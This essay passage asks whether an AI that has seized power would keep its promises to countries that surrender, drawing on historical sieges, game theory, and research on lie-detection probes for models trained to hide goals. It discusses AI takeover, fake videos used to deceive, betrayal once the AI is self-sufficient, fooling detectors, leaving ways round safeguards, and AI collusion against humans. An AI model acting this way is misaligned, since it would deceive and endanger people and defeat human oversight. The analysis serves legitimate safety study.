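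In the model, nobody ever surrenders again after one betrayal. That assumption is far too strong if people are more afraid of resisting than of being deceived, and the more frightening the conqueror is, the less he needs people to trust him. Suppose a betrayal deters only one later city in three from surrendering. R is then a third of what it was, and three cities still to come are worth 0.41 instead of 1.22. The conqueror now needs eleven cities still to come for keeping his word to be worth more than 1.

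Terror could also work against the side that used it. According to HistoryNet, the Khwarazmian ruler, Muhammad, turned down a Mongol offer of peaceful trade because he had heard that his envoy had found mountains of bones and lakes of human fat outside a Chinese city the Mongols had taken. The stories were exaggerated, but he believed them. If Genghis Khan wanted only trade, as many historians think, his reputation helped cause a war he had not planned.

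### Rhodes, 1522, and Famagusta, 1571

*Empires of the Sea* (2008), by Roger Crowley, describes one siege at which the Ottomans kept their surrender terms and another at which they broke them. In 1522 Sultan Suleiman besieged Rhodes, the base of the Knights of St John, a Catholic military order that preyed on Muslim shipping. By December, when his army had lost many men and winter had come, he offered generous terms. The knights could leave with their weapons and belongings. Islanders could leave at any time in the next three years, and those who stayed would pay no tribute for five years. He also promised to leave their churches alone and not to take their sons for his army.

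Some of Suleiman's soldiers looted houses and churches in Rhodes around Christmas 1522, before the knights had left. But on 1 January 1523 the surviving knights sailed away with many of the islanders, as agreed. The Ottomans were less careful about keeping the other terms, and later turned churches in the walled town into mosques and made Christians live outside it.

Suleiman had been sultan for only two years and would spend the next four decades attacking fortresses in Hungary and the Mediterranean, so many future defenders had reason to care how he treated the knights. Another assault on Rhodes would also have been expensive, and he may have let the knights go mainly to be rid of them. It is hard to show that any later fortress surrendered because of what he did there. The harm to him is easier to show, because the knights settled in Malta in 1530 and went back to raiding his ships, and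 the large force he sent against them in 1565 failed.

In September 1570 an Ottoman army under Lala Mustafa Pasha stormed and sacked Nicosia, the capital of Venetian Cyprus. The nearby fortress of Kyrenia surrendered soon afterwards without a fight. Mustafa sent the head of Nicosia's governor to the port of Famagusta as a warning, but the garrison there held out until August 1571. The terms were again good. The soldiers could sail to Crete, and the inhabitants could stay in their homes or leave.

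Four days after the agreement, the Venetian commander, Marcantonio Bragadin, went to Mustafa's tent to hand over the keys. Mustafa accused him of murdering Muslim prisoners and demanded a hostage to guarantee the ships' return from Crete. They quarrelled. Mustafa had the officers with Bragadin killed, enslaved soldiers already on board the ships, and nearly two weeks later had Bragadin flayed alive. Most of the Greek townspeople kept their lives and homes. The best-known accounts are Venetian, and historians can't be sure whether Bragadin had killed the prisoners.

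Famagusta was the last Venetian stronghold in Cyprus, so Mustafa had no more cities to persuade to surrender, but the empire did, because Venice still held Crete and other islands. A reputation for keeping terms would have helped the sultan more than his general, who had lost thousands of men and was there to take his revenge.

News of Bragadin's death reached the fleet of Venice and its allies shortly before they destroyed the Ottoman navy at Lepanto in October 1571. Chroniclers describe the Venetians as wild for revenge. That may have made them fight harder, but the fleet had assembled before the news arrived. In 1573 Venice made peace and gave up Cyprus. When the Ottomans took Candia, the capital of Crete, in 1669, its defenders surrendered on terms much like those at Famagusta, and this time the Ottomans let them sail away. The Venetians had not forgotten Bragadin, but after a siege of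 more than twenty years they had few better choices.

### An AI with countries still to win over

If every country surrendered to an AI at the same moment, n would be zero and there would be no later surrender to protect. R would then be worth nothing, at least with respect to people still resisting. If countries surrendered one at a time, the AI would have a reason to treat the first ones well. In Shulman's harsher version of the scenario, in which the AI attacks but protects everyone who submits, the people it protects are its best evidence to others that surrendering is safe.

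This incentive would protect people who surrender to an AI for less time than it would protect a city that surrenders to an army. An army that has spared a city usually marches on, and may not find it worthwhile to come back. The survivors of an AI takeover would stay within the AI's reach permanently, and once the last country had surrendered, the AI could break its promises to the first. Surrendering early might therefore give people months or years in which the AI had a reason to behave well, but afterwards they would be no safer than those who surrendered last.

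The AI would also have trouble deciding what to tell each country. It might press a government to surrender by saying that the others were about to do so, but a government that believed this should also conclude that the AI would soon have no one left to persuade by keeping its promises. For its reputation to be a reason to trust it, the AI would have to admit that many countries were still likely to hold out, which would encourage governments to join the resistance.

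There might be enough countries for uncertainty to restore the effect. People could easily think there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI was honest, and there are far more than ten countries. But only the surrenders that would save the AI real trouble matter, and a few industrial powers might account for most of that trouble. Governments would also be able to see the end coming, especially if they could count the AI's robots.

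Countries that had yet to surrender would learn very little from the AI's good behaviour. In Kreps and Wilson's model, as long as enough rivals are still to come, the two types of store act in the same way, so nobody learns which type they are dealing with. If an AI kept its word to twenty countries, the twenty-first might be right to expect good treatment for the time being, but it would have no better reason than the first to think the AI was honest.

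People deciding whether to surrender might not know how the AI had treated those who surrendered earlier. Merchants and refugees carried news out of Samarkand, but an AI that controlled a country's networks could stop reports from leaving and send out convincing fake videos of happy survivors. Each fake that people discovered would make them trust the next report less, even if it was true. Outside inspectors or journalists would help, as long as the AI could not choose whom they met.

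Robotic self-sufficiency lowers R even while some countries hold out. In the model, the conqueror saves 0.5 by not storming a city. An AI with a large robot army and no need for captured factories might save only 0.05. Even an endless series of surrenders would then be worth only 0.45 to it, so it would always break a promise if it could gain 1 by doing so.

The AI might gain much less than that by breaking its promise. If sparing people would use up only 0.04, one future surrender, worth 0.045, would be enough reason to keep it. R matters most when the AI is otherwise nearly indifferent between keeping and breaking the promise, because then even a small audience can determine what it does.

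People who have already surrendered would also notice whether the AI kept its promises to others. If it killed everyone in one country, workers elsewhere would expect the same and might sabotage whatever they could reach. This could give the AI a reason to keep its word even after everyone had surrendered. But that reason would last only while people could still do some damage, so it would weaken as the AI came to need them less.

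### Audiences beyond humanity

Some people reply that an AI would always have somebody left to impress. It might have to deal with other AIs on Earth, or one day meet civilisations in other parts of the universe, and they might refuse to trust an AI that had murdered people who surrendered to it. Milgrom and Roberts allow for something similar when they suggest that a firm may be playing in "some bigger game" that its rivals can't see. If there were always someone else to meet, there would be no last city, and the backward reasoning could not start. (A different argument holds that distant civilisations might care about humans and trade with the AI for their safety, which would not depend on its reputation.)

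The AI would have to think it reasonably likely that such an audience existed and that it would meet them soon enough for its reputation to matter. Suppose the AI would lose 1 unit of value by sparing humanity, a good name would be worth 1,000 units when it met the others, and there was a 1% chance of meeting them in 100 periods' time. With a discount factor δ of 0.99, that good name is worth 3.7 units today, so the AI should spare people. With δ at 0.9, it is worth less than 0.001. An AI in a hurry to expand would therefore give very little weight to neighbours it might meet in a million years.

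The others would also need to find out whether the AI had kept its terms. An AI in control of the Earth could destroy the evidence or write its own history, and anyone it met later would know this. If they would disbelieve any record it showed them, it would gain nothing by keeping an honest one. Other AIs on Earth at the time would be much better witnesses, at least if they had their own sensors and the first AI could not tamper with their memories.

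Even a well-informed audience might not care how the AI treated helpless people, unless it took this as a guide to how the AI would treat partners who could defend themselves. European history gives some reason to doubt that it would. Eighteenth-century officers who gave each other honourable terms applied those ideals only to enemies they considered civilised, as Daly notes, and often behaved differently in the colonies. This did not damage their reputations with one another. AIs might likewise keep their agreements with other AIs and agree among themselves that promises to humans did not count.

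An audience could also draw the opposite lesson. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the game has no end, a very large number of outcomes are stable, including one where every rival stays out because the store would fight and another where every rival enters because it never does. Strangers who expected honourable AIs to keep their word to the weak would give an AI a reason to do so. If they took mercy as a sign that the AI could be pushed around, it might gain more respect by showing none. The argument from a distant audience therefore works only if the AI has some idea of what that audience admires, and nobody on Earth has any evidence about that.

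## Ways to check or enforce the promise

Once the last country had surrendered, an AI would have little reputation left to protect, so people would need some other assurance. They could check whether the AI would keep its word before they surrendered, while they could still refuse. Or they could enforce the promise by making sure that the AI would lose something by breaking it. Enforcement would have to work years later, when the AI was deciding whether to betray them.

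### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a driver whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight (Parfit, 1984, *Reasons and Persons*). The driver offers the only other person around, a stranger with a car, a large reward for a lift home, but he can't pay until they get there. By then he will no longer need the stranger, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for himself. He is also a hopeless liar, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. The stranger sees that he won't pay, so the driver spends the night in the desert.

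The driver would have done better to be trustworthy, even though he would have had to pay the reward. But he can't simply decide to pay. Parfit argues that the driver knows he will have no reason to pay once he is home, and nobody can decide to do something they know they won't do. He would have to become a trustworthy person before the stranger looked at him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, later wrote a version with higher stakes, which Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* reproduces. The traveller is about to die of thirst, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who is very good at reading faces. Ekman can therefore spot a false promise even if the traveller is not a bad liar. An AI that offers survival in exchange for surrender is in the traveller's position. It needs help now and can do its part only later, so it would benefit from being the kind of agent that keeps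 promises if people could see that it was one.

Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that the traveller has a reason to be someone who pays even if the rescuer is only fairly good at reading faces. Suppose his life is worth $1,000,000 to him and the ride costs $1,000. If the rescuer picks up 51% of people who would pay and 50% of people who wouldn't, being a payer is worth $509,490 to him on average, compared with $500,000 for being a cheat.

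### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can, in principle, do much better than Ekman, because one program can read another's code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied what happens when two programs read each other's code before playing a single round of the game. Each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The two countries deciding separately whether to surrender to an AI face the same problem.

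The simplest solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Nobody can exploit it, but it would defect against a program that behaved identically but had one extra space in its code. Another idea is to run the other program and see what it does, but if both programs do this, neither ever finishes.

FairBot, the main program in the 2014 work, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

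Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious because each seems to be waiting for the other. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose that a proof of S existed.
2. Each FairBot would find the proof and learn from it that the other cooperates. Each would then cooperate, which would make S true.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so their system of proof can itself prove that if S has a proof, S is true.
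4. A result in logic called Löb's theorem states that whenever such a system can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement too.
5. So there is a proof of S. Both programs find it and cooperate.

This FairBot can search for a proof without a time limit, which no real program can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots with a limit on proof length also cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how high the limit must be as an open problem.

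Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against a program that always cooperates. People who would surrender to an AI no matter what they learned about it would be like that last program. An AI that reasoned like PrudentBot would keep its promise only to people who could inspect it and would have refused to surrender if they had found that it would break the promise.

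FairBot also has an easier task than people would. It has to predict one move by a program whose code is fixed and available to it, whereas people would have to predict what an AI will do years later, after it has rewritten itself many times.

### The argument that keepers gain nothing

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose institute did the FairBot work, conclude that humans can't make deals this way. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider an AI that people could still shut down and that promises them a share of the universe if they let it grow. Their argument has six steps when applied to a surrender offer.

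1. Once the AI is far more powerful than people, they can't punish it, and keeping the promise costs it something.
2. So unless it values keeping promises for their own sake, which Yudkowsky and Soares think unlikely, it has a reason to be a keeper only if that helps it get the deal in the first place.
3. Being a keeper helps only if people accept offers from keepers and refuse offers from breakers.
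4. People can't tell keepers from breakers, because a breaker will say whatever a keeper would say.
5. People must therefore accept both or refuse both.
6. Either way, the AI gains nothing by being a keeper, so it will be a breaker.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare trusting an AI's promise to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. If you can't tell which kind he is selling, you should buy only if you think there is more than an 80% chance that the car works. But if the salesman can see that you know nothing about cars, he will bring out a broken one. A mechanic could get a good car from the same showroom. Telling yourself that you have no other way to get a car doesn't make the one you buy more likely to work, and the same would apply to people who had to choose between trusting an AI and dying.

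An AI could offer people tools for reading its mind, but they would have no way to tell whether the tools worked. It could also help them build safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to design strong safeguards could also leave itself a way round them.

If all six steps hold, the argument removes one reason for keeping the promise. The AI might still spare people because it would lose more by attacking them than by leaving them alone. Experiments can best test the fourth step, that people can't tell an AI that would keep its promise from one that would break it.

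### Reading an AI's intentions

Interpretability researchers use probes, small programs that learn to recognise patterns in an AI model's internal activity, such as those that occur when it lies. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probes caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging only 1% of honest answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in how that work had set the threshold for flagging an answer, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught to 73%.

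Researchers had mostly tested lie detectors on models that they had told to lie. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, then tried a harder test, using 13 models that they had trained to hide something. One model believed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender.

The researchers scored each detector by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed, so guessing would score 0.5. Three detectors that did not read the models' written reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on models told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained liars. A fourth, which read the reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying. The researchers concluded that none of these detectors could support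 confident claims about what a model believes.

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did much better with larger probes and about 163,000 training examples. In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, and one of them was lying. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so the text gave no way to tell which one, but the probe still caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the true denials.

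So the fourth step is no longer safe for lies that a model knowingly tells about its present goals. A promise to spare people is harder to check because it concerns what the AI will do later. An AI might sincerely intend to keep its word, pass a perfect lie detector, and then change its mind. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) suggests how this could happen. It compares two equally hostile models, one that knowingly deceives people and one that has come to believe its hostility is justified. The probes flagged the first 96% of the time and the second only 21%, less often than they flagged an ordinary honest model.

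An AI might also already be disposed to betray people once robots can replace them, even if nothing in its present situation triggers that behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a technique that could help reveal such a disposition. Researchers retrained a small part of a model on a few fixed examples and brought out hidden behaviours without knowing what would normally trigger them. But they did this in controlled settings, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that tools that work on behaviours planted by researchers may not work on those that arise naturally.

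All these researchers also had the models on their own computers. An AI that had escaped would have to hand over a copy of itself, and people would need to know that the copy wasn't a decoy.

### What a partial check is worth

Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that the AI is sincere, and they will surrender only if it passes a lie detector. The table uses the probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues, along with the best and middle scores of the three weaker detectors from Cooney and colleagues. The figures for the latter two detectors rest on the assumption that each is wrong about liars and honest models at the same rate.

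| Detector | Sincere AIs that pass | Lying AIs that pass | Chance that an AI that passes is sincere | Being a keeper pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% of lies caught, 3% false alarms | 97% | 6% | 80% | 94% of the gain |
| Score of 0.65 | 65% | 35% | 32% | 46% of the gain |
| Score of 0.52 | 52% | 48% | 21% | 8% of the gain |

The last column shows the choice from the AI's side. Suppose the AI gains G from people's surrender and gives up K by keeping the promise. A keeper can then expect its chance of passing times G − K, and a breaker can expect its own chance of passing times G. Even with the worst detector, being a keeper is better as long as K is less than 8% of G. Leaving people alive might take much less than that, so even a test that barely beats guessing could give an AI a reason to be a keeper. The argument that keepers gain nothing holds only if they are almost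 impossible to tell apart from breakers.

But the last column also assumes that the detector picks up what the AI will do, and that the AI can commit its later self to the promise. If half of all sincere AIs eventually changed their minds, the 80% in the first row would fall to 40%. The column also assumes that people would refuse an AI that fails the test. If they were frightened enough to surrender whether or not it passed, keepers would again gain nothing. An AI might also practise until it could fool the detector, which Cooney and colleagues did not test.

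### Hostages and the power to destroy

Enforcement works through E, the penalty term in the keeping condition. E is the chance that others succeed in imposing the penalty, multiplied by what the AI would then lose. If people have a 50% chance of destroying data centres worth 100 to the AI, E is 50. If robots later build so many more data centres that the original ones are worth only 1, and guard the originals so well that people's chance of destroying them falls to 10%, E is 0.1.

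Taking hostages is an old way to enforce a promise, but it binds only the side that gives them. The hostages Rome took from Carthage did nothing to make Rome keep its word, so people surrendering to an AI would need hostages from the AI. A copy of the AI would be a poor hostage, because the AI could easily make another. Computer chips would be better while they were scarce. Once the AI could use robots to sustain itself without human help, people would need to hold something that it still valued, could not replace and could not take back by force, and it is hard to think of an example.

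People might instead keep the ability to destroy things the AI controls, for instance with nuclear weapons or switches that cut off its electricity. They already have this ability while they run the power stations. Once the AI is self-sufficient, the weapons would have to destroy more of its industry than its robots could quickly repair, and the AI would have to be unable to disable the weapons first. Someone would also have to be alive and willing to use them, unless they were triggered automatically. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of Soviet nuclear controls that sensors alone could presumably trigger. But an AI might be able to fool the sensors, and a false alarm could start the war that people had surrendered to avoid.

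### Jerusalem, 1187

In July 1187 Saladin, the sultan of Egypt and Syria, destroyed the army of the Kingdom of Jerusalem, a Christian state founded by crusaders. Balian of Ibelin, one of the nobles who escaped, asked Saladin's permission to fetch his family from Jerusalem. Saladin agreed after Balian swore to stay only one day and not to fight. The inhabitants begged Balian to lead the city's defence. The patriarch, who led the city's church, released him from his oath, and he stayed. Saladin still sent an escort to take Balian's wife and children to safety.

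Saladin reached Jerusalem on 20 September, and nine days later his men brought down part of the wall. When Balian offered to surrender, Saladin replied that he had sworn to take the city by force and would accept only an unconditional surrender. Balian reportedly threatened that the defenders would destroy the Muslim holy places, kill their own families and 5,000 Muslim slaves, and burn everything of value. Saladin then agreed to let the inhabitants buy their freedom, at ten dinars for a man, five for a woman and two for a child. He also accepted 30,000 dinars for 7,000 people who could not pay.

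If the reports are accurate, the threat was about as good a deterrent as a losing side could have. Saladin badly wanted the holy places, which were irreplaceable and under the defenders' control. People who expected a massacre had little to lose by carrying out the threat.

The threat helps explain why Saladin granted terms, but not why he kept them. Once the defenders opened the city on 2 October, his troops controlled the holy places, and E was close to zero while most of the Christians were still inside the walls. Saladin still largely kept his word. Cavalry escorted the people who had paid, and he freed many others without ransom, including old people who couldn't pay. About 15,000 others who had no ransom went into slavery, which the terms allowed. Keeping the terms did not mean treating everyone well, and Saladin's secretary wrote with relish about the rape of women among the captives.

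Saladin had other reasons to keep the agreement. The ransoms brought in money, and other strongholds had yet to surrender. Generosity probably mattered too, since he released more people than he had promised to. Releasing them also carried a risk. The port of Tyre, which still held out against him, took in refugees who could fight, and he besieged it again without success.

The threat itself would have protected the Christians only if they had kept control of the holy places until the last of them had left. Similarly, people could use a threat to get good terms from an AI, then lose the means to carry it out by keeping their side of the deal. They would also need to threaten something that mattered to the AI as much as the holy places did to Saladin. An AI that wanted energy and raw materials might not care which power stations and mines it got them from.

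### Rival AIs and transfers in stages

Another AI might be able to punish a breach when people no longer could, much as outside powers protected disarmed rebels in Walter's study of civil wars. Once the first AI was self-sufficient, the rival would need its own industrial base, strong enough to do the first AI serious harm. It would also have to notice if people started dying, and prefer punishing the first AI to sharing the proceeds. Levine warns that AIs able to read each other's code could collude against humans in ways that humans could neither match nor detect.

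A rival AI could also help people check the promise. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes chains of trust, in which one party can't judge another directly but trusts a third that can. For example, people might have worked for years with an AI built enough like the one making the promise to understand it. The same essay suggests that several AIs could jointly build an arbitrator to judge whether each of them means what it says. It also expresses doubt that AIs will find one another easy to understand if they are as messy inside as today's models. In either case, people would have to trust one AI's report about another, so they would need good evidence that at least one of the AIs was on their side.

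People could also hand over power in stages, giving up the next set of data centres only after the AI had kept its side of the last stage. That gives the AI a reason to behave well as long as the remaining stages are worth more to it than betrayal, but the arrangement can unravel from the end, like the row of cities. The end could also come early and without warning, because once robots can build whatever people are holding back, the remaining stages are worth nothing to the AI, even if people still have half their data centres.

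Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more promising version, in which two superintelligent AIs supervise the construction of a third that both trust. They gradually transfer power to it until it is strong enough to carry out their deal. If people and an AI did this, the new AI would need to control enough of the robots to defeat the first. That protection could last after the first AI became self-sufficient, unlike a threat that depends on human labour. But people would have to know that the new AI would protect them, and that may be no easier to judge than whether the first would keep its promise.

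### How a powerful state could promise restraint

States racing to build superhuman AI also need ways to reassure rivals who might otherwise attack first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States, if it were far ahead, could convince other countries that it would not use its advantage to destroy them. Researchers at the American think tanks CSIS and RAND have discussed similar ideas in shorter papers.

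Making a large sacrifice to show good faith is nearly useless. A state that secretly plans to crush its rivals gains even more than a peaceful state from avoiding an early attack, so it will make any sacrifice the peaceful state would. For the same reason, people could learn little about an AI's intentions if it cured diseases or gave away technology before asking them to surrender.

A penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it is at least as large as what the state would gain by breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that a damaged reputation would be enough, since a dominant state might no longer care what others thought. They discuss three stronger mechanisms, all speculative.

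- In an escrow, a third party holds something valuable and destroys or keeps it if the state breaks its promise. The United States could put many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely.
- Active shields are weapons that work only in defence, for example missiles that can't fire until an enemy has attacked.
- Automatic degradation damages the state's own assets if it strikes first, perhaps by cutting the power to its military data centres.

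Escrow and automatic degradation leave the state able to attack and make it pay for doing so. The payment has to keep up with the state's growing wealth, because chips worth a fortune today might be worth very little to a country whose AI had transformed its economy. The state might also seize the chips back, although it would then have to attack two countries at once. (Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests escrow for the reverse problem, in which humans try to make credible promises to AIs.)

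Active shields would make an attack impossible, or at least likely to fail, so they don't depend on how much the attacker would lose by attacking. They would have to make up a large part of the state's arsenal, and rivals would need to check that the state had no ordinary weapons hidden. An AI could offer people robots that were physically unable to harm them. Once the AI was self-sufficient, though, those robots could build others without the restriction, so inspectors would need access to every factory for as long as the promise was supposed to last.

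Patell and Guest are more hopeful about states than this might suggest, because rivals may doubt that the United States could or would destroy them. A little reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war, and it might need to last only until the rivals caught up. People who surrendered to an AI would probably never catch up, so their safeguards would have to last indefinitely and carry over each time the AI designed its own replacement. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same limits, but they expect this to be extremely difficult to achieve. It could also lock in any mistakes in those limits.

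## Whether an AI would keep its word with nothing forcing it to

Philosophers and lawyers have argued for centuries about whether someone who promises a robber money to save their own life has to pay it. When people surrender to an AI in exchange for survival, the promise comes instead from the one making the threat, and it falls due later, when checks and penalties may no longer work. Whether the AI would owe people their lives is a separate question from whether it would spare them, because it might kill or spare them regardless of what it owed.

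### What the AI would owe

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a promise made out of fear is still binding. Otherwise, he thought, nobody would have a duty to obey any government, because people accept all governments out of fear. In the chapter *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, he says that a prisoner of war who promises a ransom for his life must pay it, and that a weak prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it unless he later has some new and just cause for fear.

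A victor's duties to an enemy who surrenders depend on whether he promised to spare the enemy's life. According to Hobbes, a victor owes nothing to someone who surrenders without such a promise, and who therefore "hath not his life given, but deferred till further deliberation". The forty men at Therapia surrendered in this way when they told Mehmed to do as he pleased with them. An AI that offers to spare people if they surrender, however, has made a promise.

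Hobbes would not let the AI break its promise on the grounds that it too had promised under duress, while people could still shut it down, because he holds that a fear that did not stop someone from promising cannot excuse them from keeping the promise. He also thinks nobody can give up the right to defend their own life, so people who had surrendered could fight back if the AI came to kill them, and the AI could not fairly call this a breach of the terms.

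The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, writing a generation before Hobbes, was less willing to enforce promises made out of fear. In *On Good Faith Between Enemies*, he generally releases people from promises extorted by unjust threats, but he makes an exception for formally declared wars between states, because wars could never end if the losers could disown their treaties. An AI that had escaped from a company would look more like a pirate than a state. On this view, people might not owe it the obedience they had promised, but it would still be obliged to spare their lives as long as they kept their side of the agreement. Grotius adds that someone who extorts a promise in an unjust war cannot in good conscience keep what they gain from it. By that standard, an AI that kept its word would still have no right to the world it had taken.

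An AI could accept all of this and still break its promise. Hobbes did not expect obligation to have much effect by itself. He thought that anyone who keeps their side of a bargain first, without a power strong enough to compel the other side, "does but betray himselfe to his enemy". He named only two things that strengthen people's promises: fear of the consequences of breaking them and pride in not needing to. He called this pride "a Generosity too rarely found to be presumed on". If a self-sufficient AI has no consequences to fear, people would be relying on something like this pride, or on some concern for their lives.

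V in the keeping condition is H + C, the sum of these two motives. H, for honour, is how much the AI would give up because it has promised. C, for concern, is how much it would give up to keep people alive whether or not it had promised anything. If the other four reasons have fallen to zero, the AI keeps its promise when H + C is at least K, what it gives up by leaving people alive.

### The case that AIs will have no honour

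Yudkowsky and Soares expect H to be close to zero. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* starts from the odd fact that people sometimes keep promises to those who can do nothing more for them. A reputation for honesty helped our ancestors, who dealt with the same people again and again. Keeping promises only when their reputation was at stake would have helped them even more, but that behavior was hard to evolve because the benefits of a good reputation come long after the honest act. A general dislike of lying and cheating evolved more easily.

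Developers train AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a model so that it performs better on examples. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this process would take the same shortcut. They compare honour to curiosity. A capable AI will look for new information when that is useful, but there is no reason to expect it to enjoy murder mysteries. Likewise, it will keep promises when that is useful, and it doesn't need a sense of honour to do so.

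Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that humans don't keep their word consistently. All or nearly all known cultures have the idea of a promise, but not all of them think that promises to strangers count. European settlers broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, although in some cases the Europeans mostly kept their side. If developers deliberately trained an AI to keep deals, Yudkowsky and Soares think it would end up wanting something only distantly related to keeping them. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar and fat because it once helped them survive and reproduce, and people then invented ice cream. An AI with a similarly distorted taste for promises might, for example, make billions of trivial ones to itself and keep them all.

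The evolutionary part of this argument is plausible but hard to test. Soares describes a rival explanation in *Niceness is unnatural*, whose title gives Soares's own opinion. People are fairly good at spotting someone who wants to make deals with them but doesn't really care about them, and those who are spotted do worse. If so, evolution rewarded real caring because others could detect it. Training might also reward real caring in an AI if developers could see its motives, but not if they could see only its behaviour.

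Gradient descent might also produce a general rule more easily than one with an exception. To learn "keep promises unless nobody can punish you", a model needs examples in which it gained by breaking a promise. If there are few of these in its training, it may learn to keep promises in general, much as people did. If it often earns rewards by claiming to have finished work it hasn't done, it may learn the exception. The argument from evolution can't settle which will happen, because that depends on how developers train the AI.

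### Promises made by an earlier version

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, because developers train them to talk like honourable people and this "mask" still has a lot of control over what they do. They expect the mask to fail as the AI becomes superintelligent, and they suggest thinking of the smarter system as a different person. Most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at four. Grotius similarly thought that an oath could make even an extorted promise binding on the person who swore it, but not on that person's heirs.

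Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the comparison with a four-year-old needs caution. One important difference is that an AI that improves itself has some choice about what its later versions will want, whereas a four-year-old doesn't design the adult they become. If the AI values keeping its word, it has a reason to pass that value on, but it may not succeed. If each new version has a 99% chance of inheriting the commitment from the one before, the chance that it survives 100 versions is only 37%. At 99.9%, it is 90%. The AI that made the promise could be sincere and still be wrong about how reliably it can pass the commitment on.

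### The case for an honourable AI

A writer who signs as Kaarel argues in *Honorable AI* (2025) that there could be a mind that keeps its promises even in extreme situations. Kaarel proposes a plan, while also calling it silly, in which people would find or make an honourable AI of about human intelligence. They would offer it half the universe in return for stopping anyone from building other powerful AIs for a thousand years, while disturbing human life as little as possible. If it promised to do this, they would let it grow more powerful.

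The AI would need two traits, but it wouldn't need to like people. First, it never lies, and never confuses itself on purpose so that it can say something false. Second, it can commit itself, meaning it can turn itself into an agent that will do a particular thing and can tell whether it has succeeded.

1. People offer the AI the deal and ask whether it will do its part.
2. It doesn't lie, so it can only give a truthful yes or a truthful no.
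3. It would rather have the deal than nothing, so it would prefer to be able to say yes truthfully.
4. It therefore makes itself into an agent that will keep the promise, and says yes.
5. Once it is powerful, it does what it said, because that is now the kind of agent it is.

Kaarel expects that nearly all honourable minds would treat people much worse if those minds hadn't promised anything. The plan therefore depends on H and hardly at all on C.

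*Honorable AI* also argues that honour is easier to get than human values. If we picked a creature at random from all the planets where evolution has produced minds about as intelligent as ours, it would almost certainly not want the future that people want. Even a second Earth with different humans on it would aim for a different future, if only because we wouldn't be in it. Honour towards strangers is a single trait, and some people seem to have it. Kaarel claims only that honour is easier to get, not that it is likely. In the discussion below the note, Kaarel puts the chance that such a creature would be honest with humans at one in ten billion or more.

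Some of the many doubts Kaarel lists about the plan apply directly to surrender offers. People who are honourable in daily life might not think a promise to strange aliens counts. The AI might have to keep its promise for what feels to it like a million years. Some honourable minds may also think it acceptable to lie when the alternative is death, and an AI that people could shut down might see its own position that way. Hobbes would say it was still bound by its promise, but an AI might not agree. Kaarel can't name anyone who seems more than 90% likely to make such a promise to aliens and keep it, but thinks some investigation would find someone.

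One commenter on *Honorable AI* argued that a more natural rule is to be honest with minds that can tell whether you are honest and to deceive the rest. This rule would serve the AI's interests better, and people would probably be among those it deceived. The commenter also asked why anyone should keep a promise to aliens who eat babies if tricking them would work. An AI that cared strongly about something might likewise see its promise to humanity as an obstacle to preventing what it considered an atrocity.

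Kaarel's reply describes two ways an AI could lose its honour as it became more intelligent. It might stop being honest in new dealings with minds that can't read it, or it might drop promises it has already made. Kaarel thinks the second is less likely, and that the plan might survive either, because the AI may be able to stop people from building other AIs without becoming intelligent enough to drop its promise. But people who had surrendered would need the promise to last however intelligent the AI became. Kaarel adds that an agent that keeps its word even to those who can't check will receive more offers. That gives the AI a reason to become honourable early on, but an AI that already controls the world has little use for more offers.

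### Would an honourable AI be making this offer?

Kaarel's plan has people choose the AI before it has any power. With a surrender offer, people have to deal with whichever AI escaped and threatened them, and most honourable AIs would probably never make such a threat. Suppose one AI in five is honourable, and an honourable AI is a tenth as likely as one that isn't to try to seize power by threats. Then about 2.4% of the AIs that make surrender offers would be honourable.

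An AI that behaved badly before making the offer could in principle still keep its word. Grotius thought that deceiving an enemy was sometimes lawful in war but that breaking a promise to him was not, because a promise gives the enemy a new right. Generals have hidden their armies and lied about their plans, and then kept the surrender terms they signed. If an AI had only hidden its intentions from its developers, without promising them anything, people would have less reason to distrust its word than if it had broken an explicit promise.

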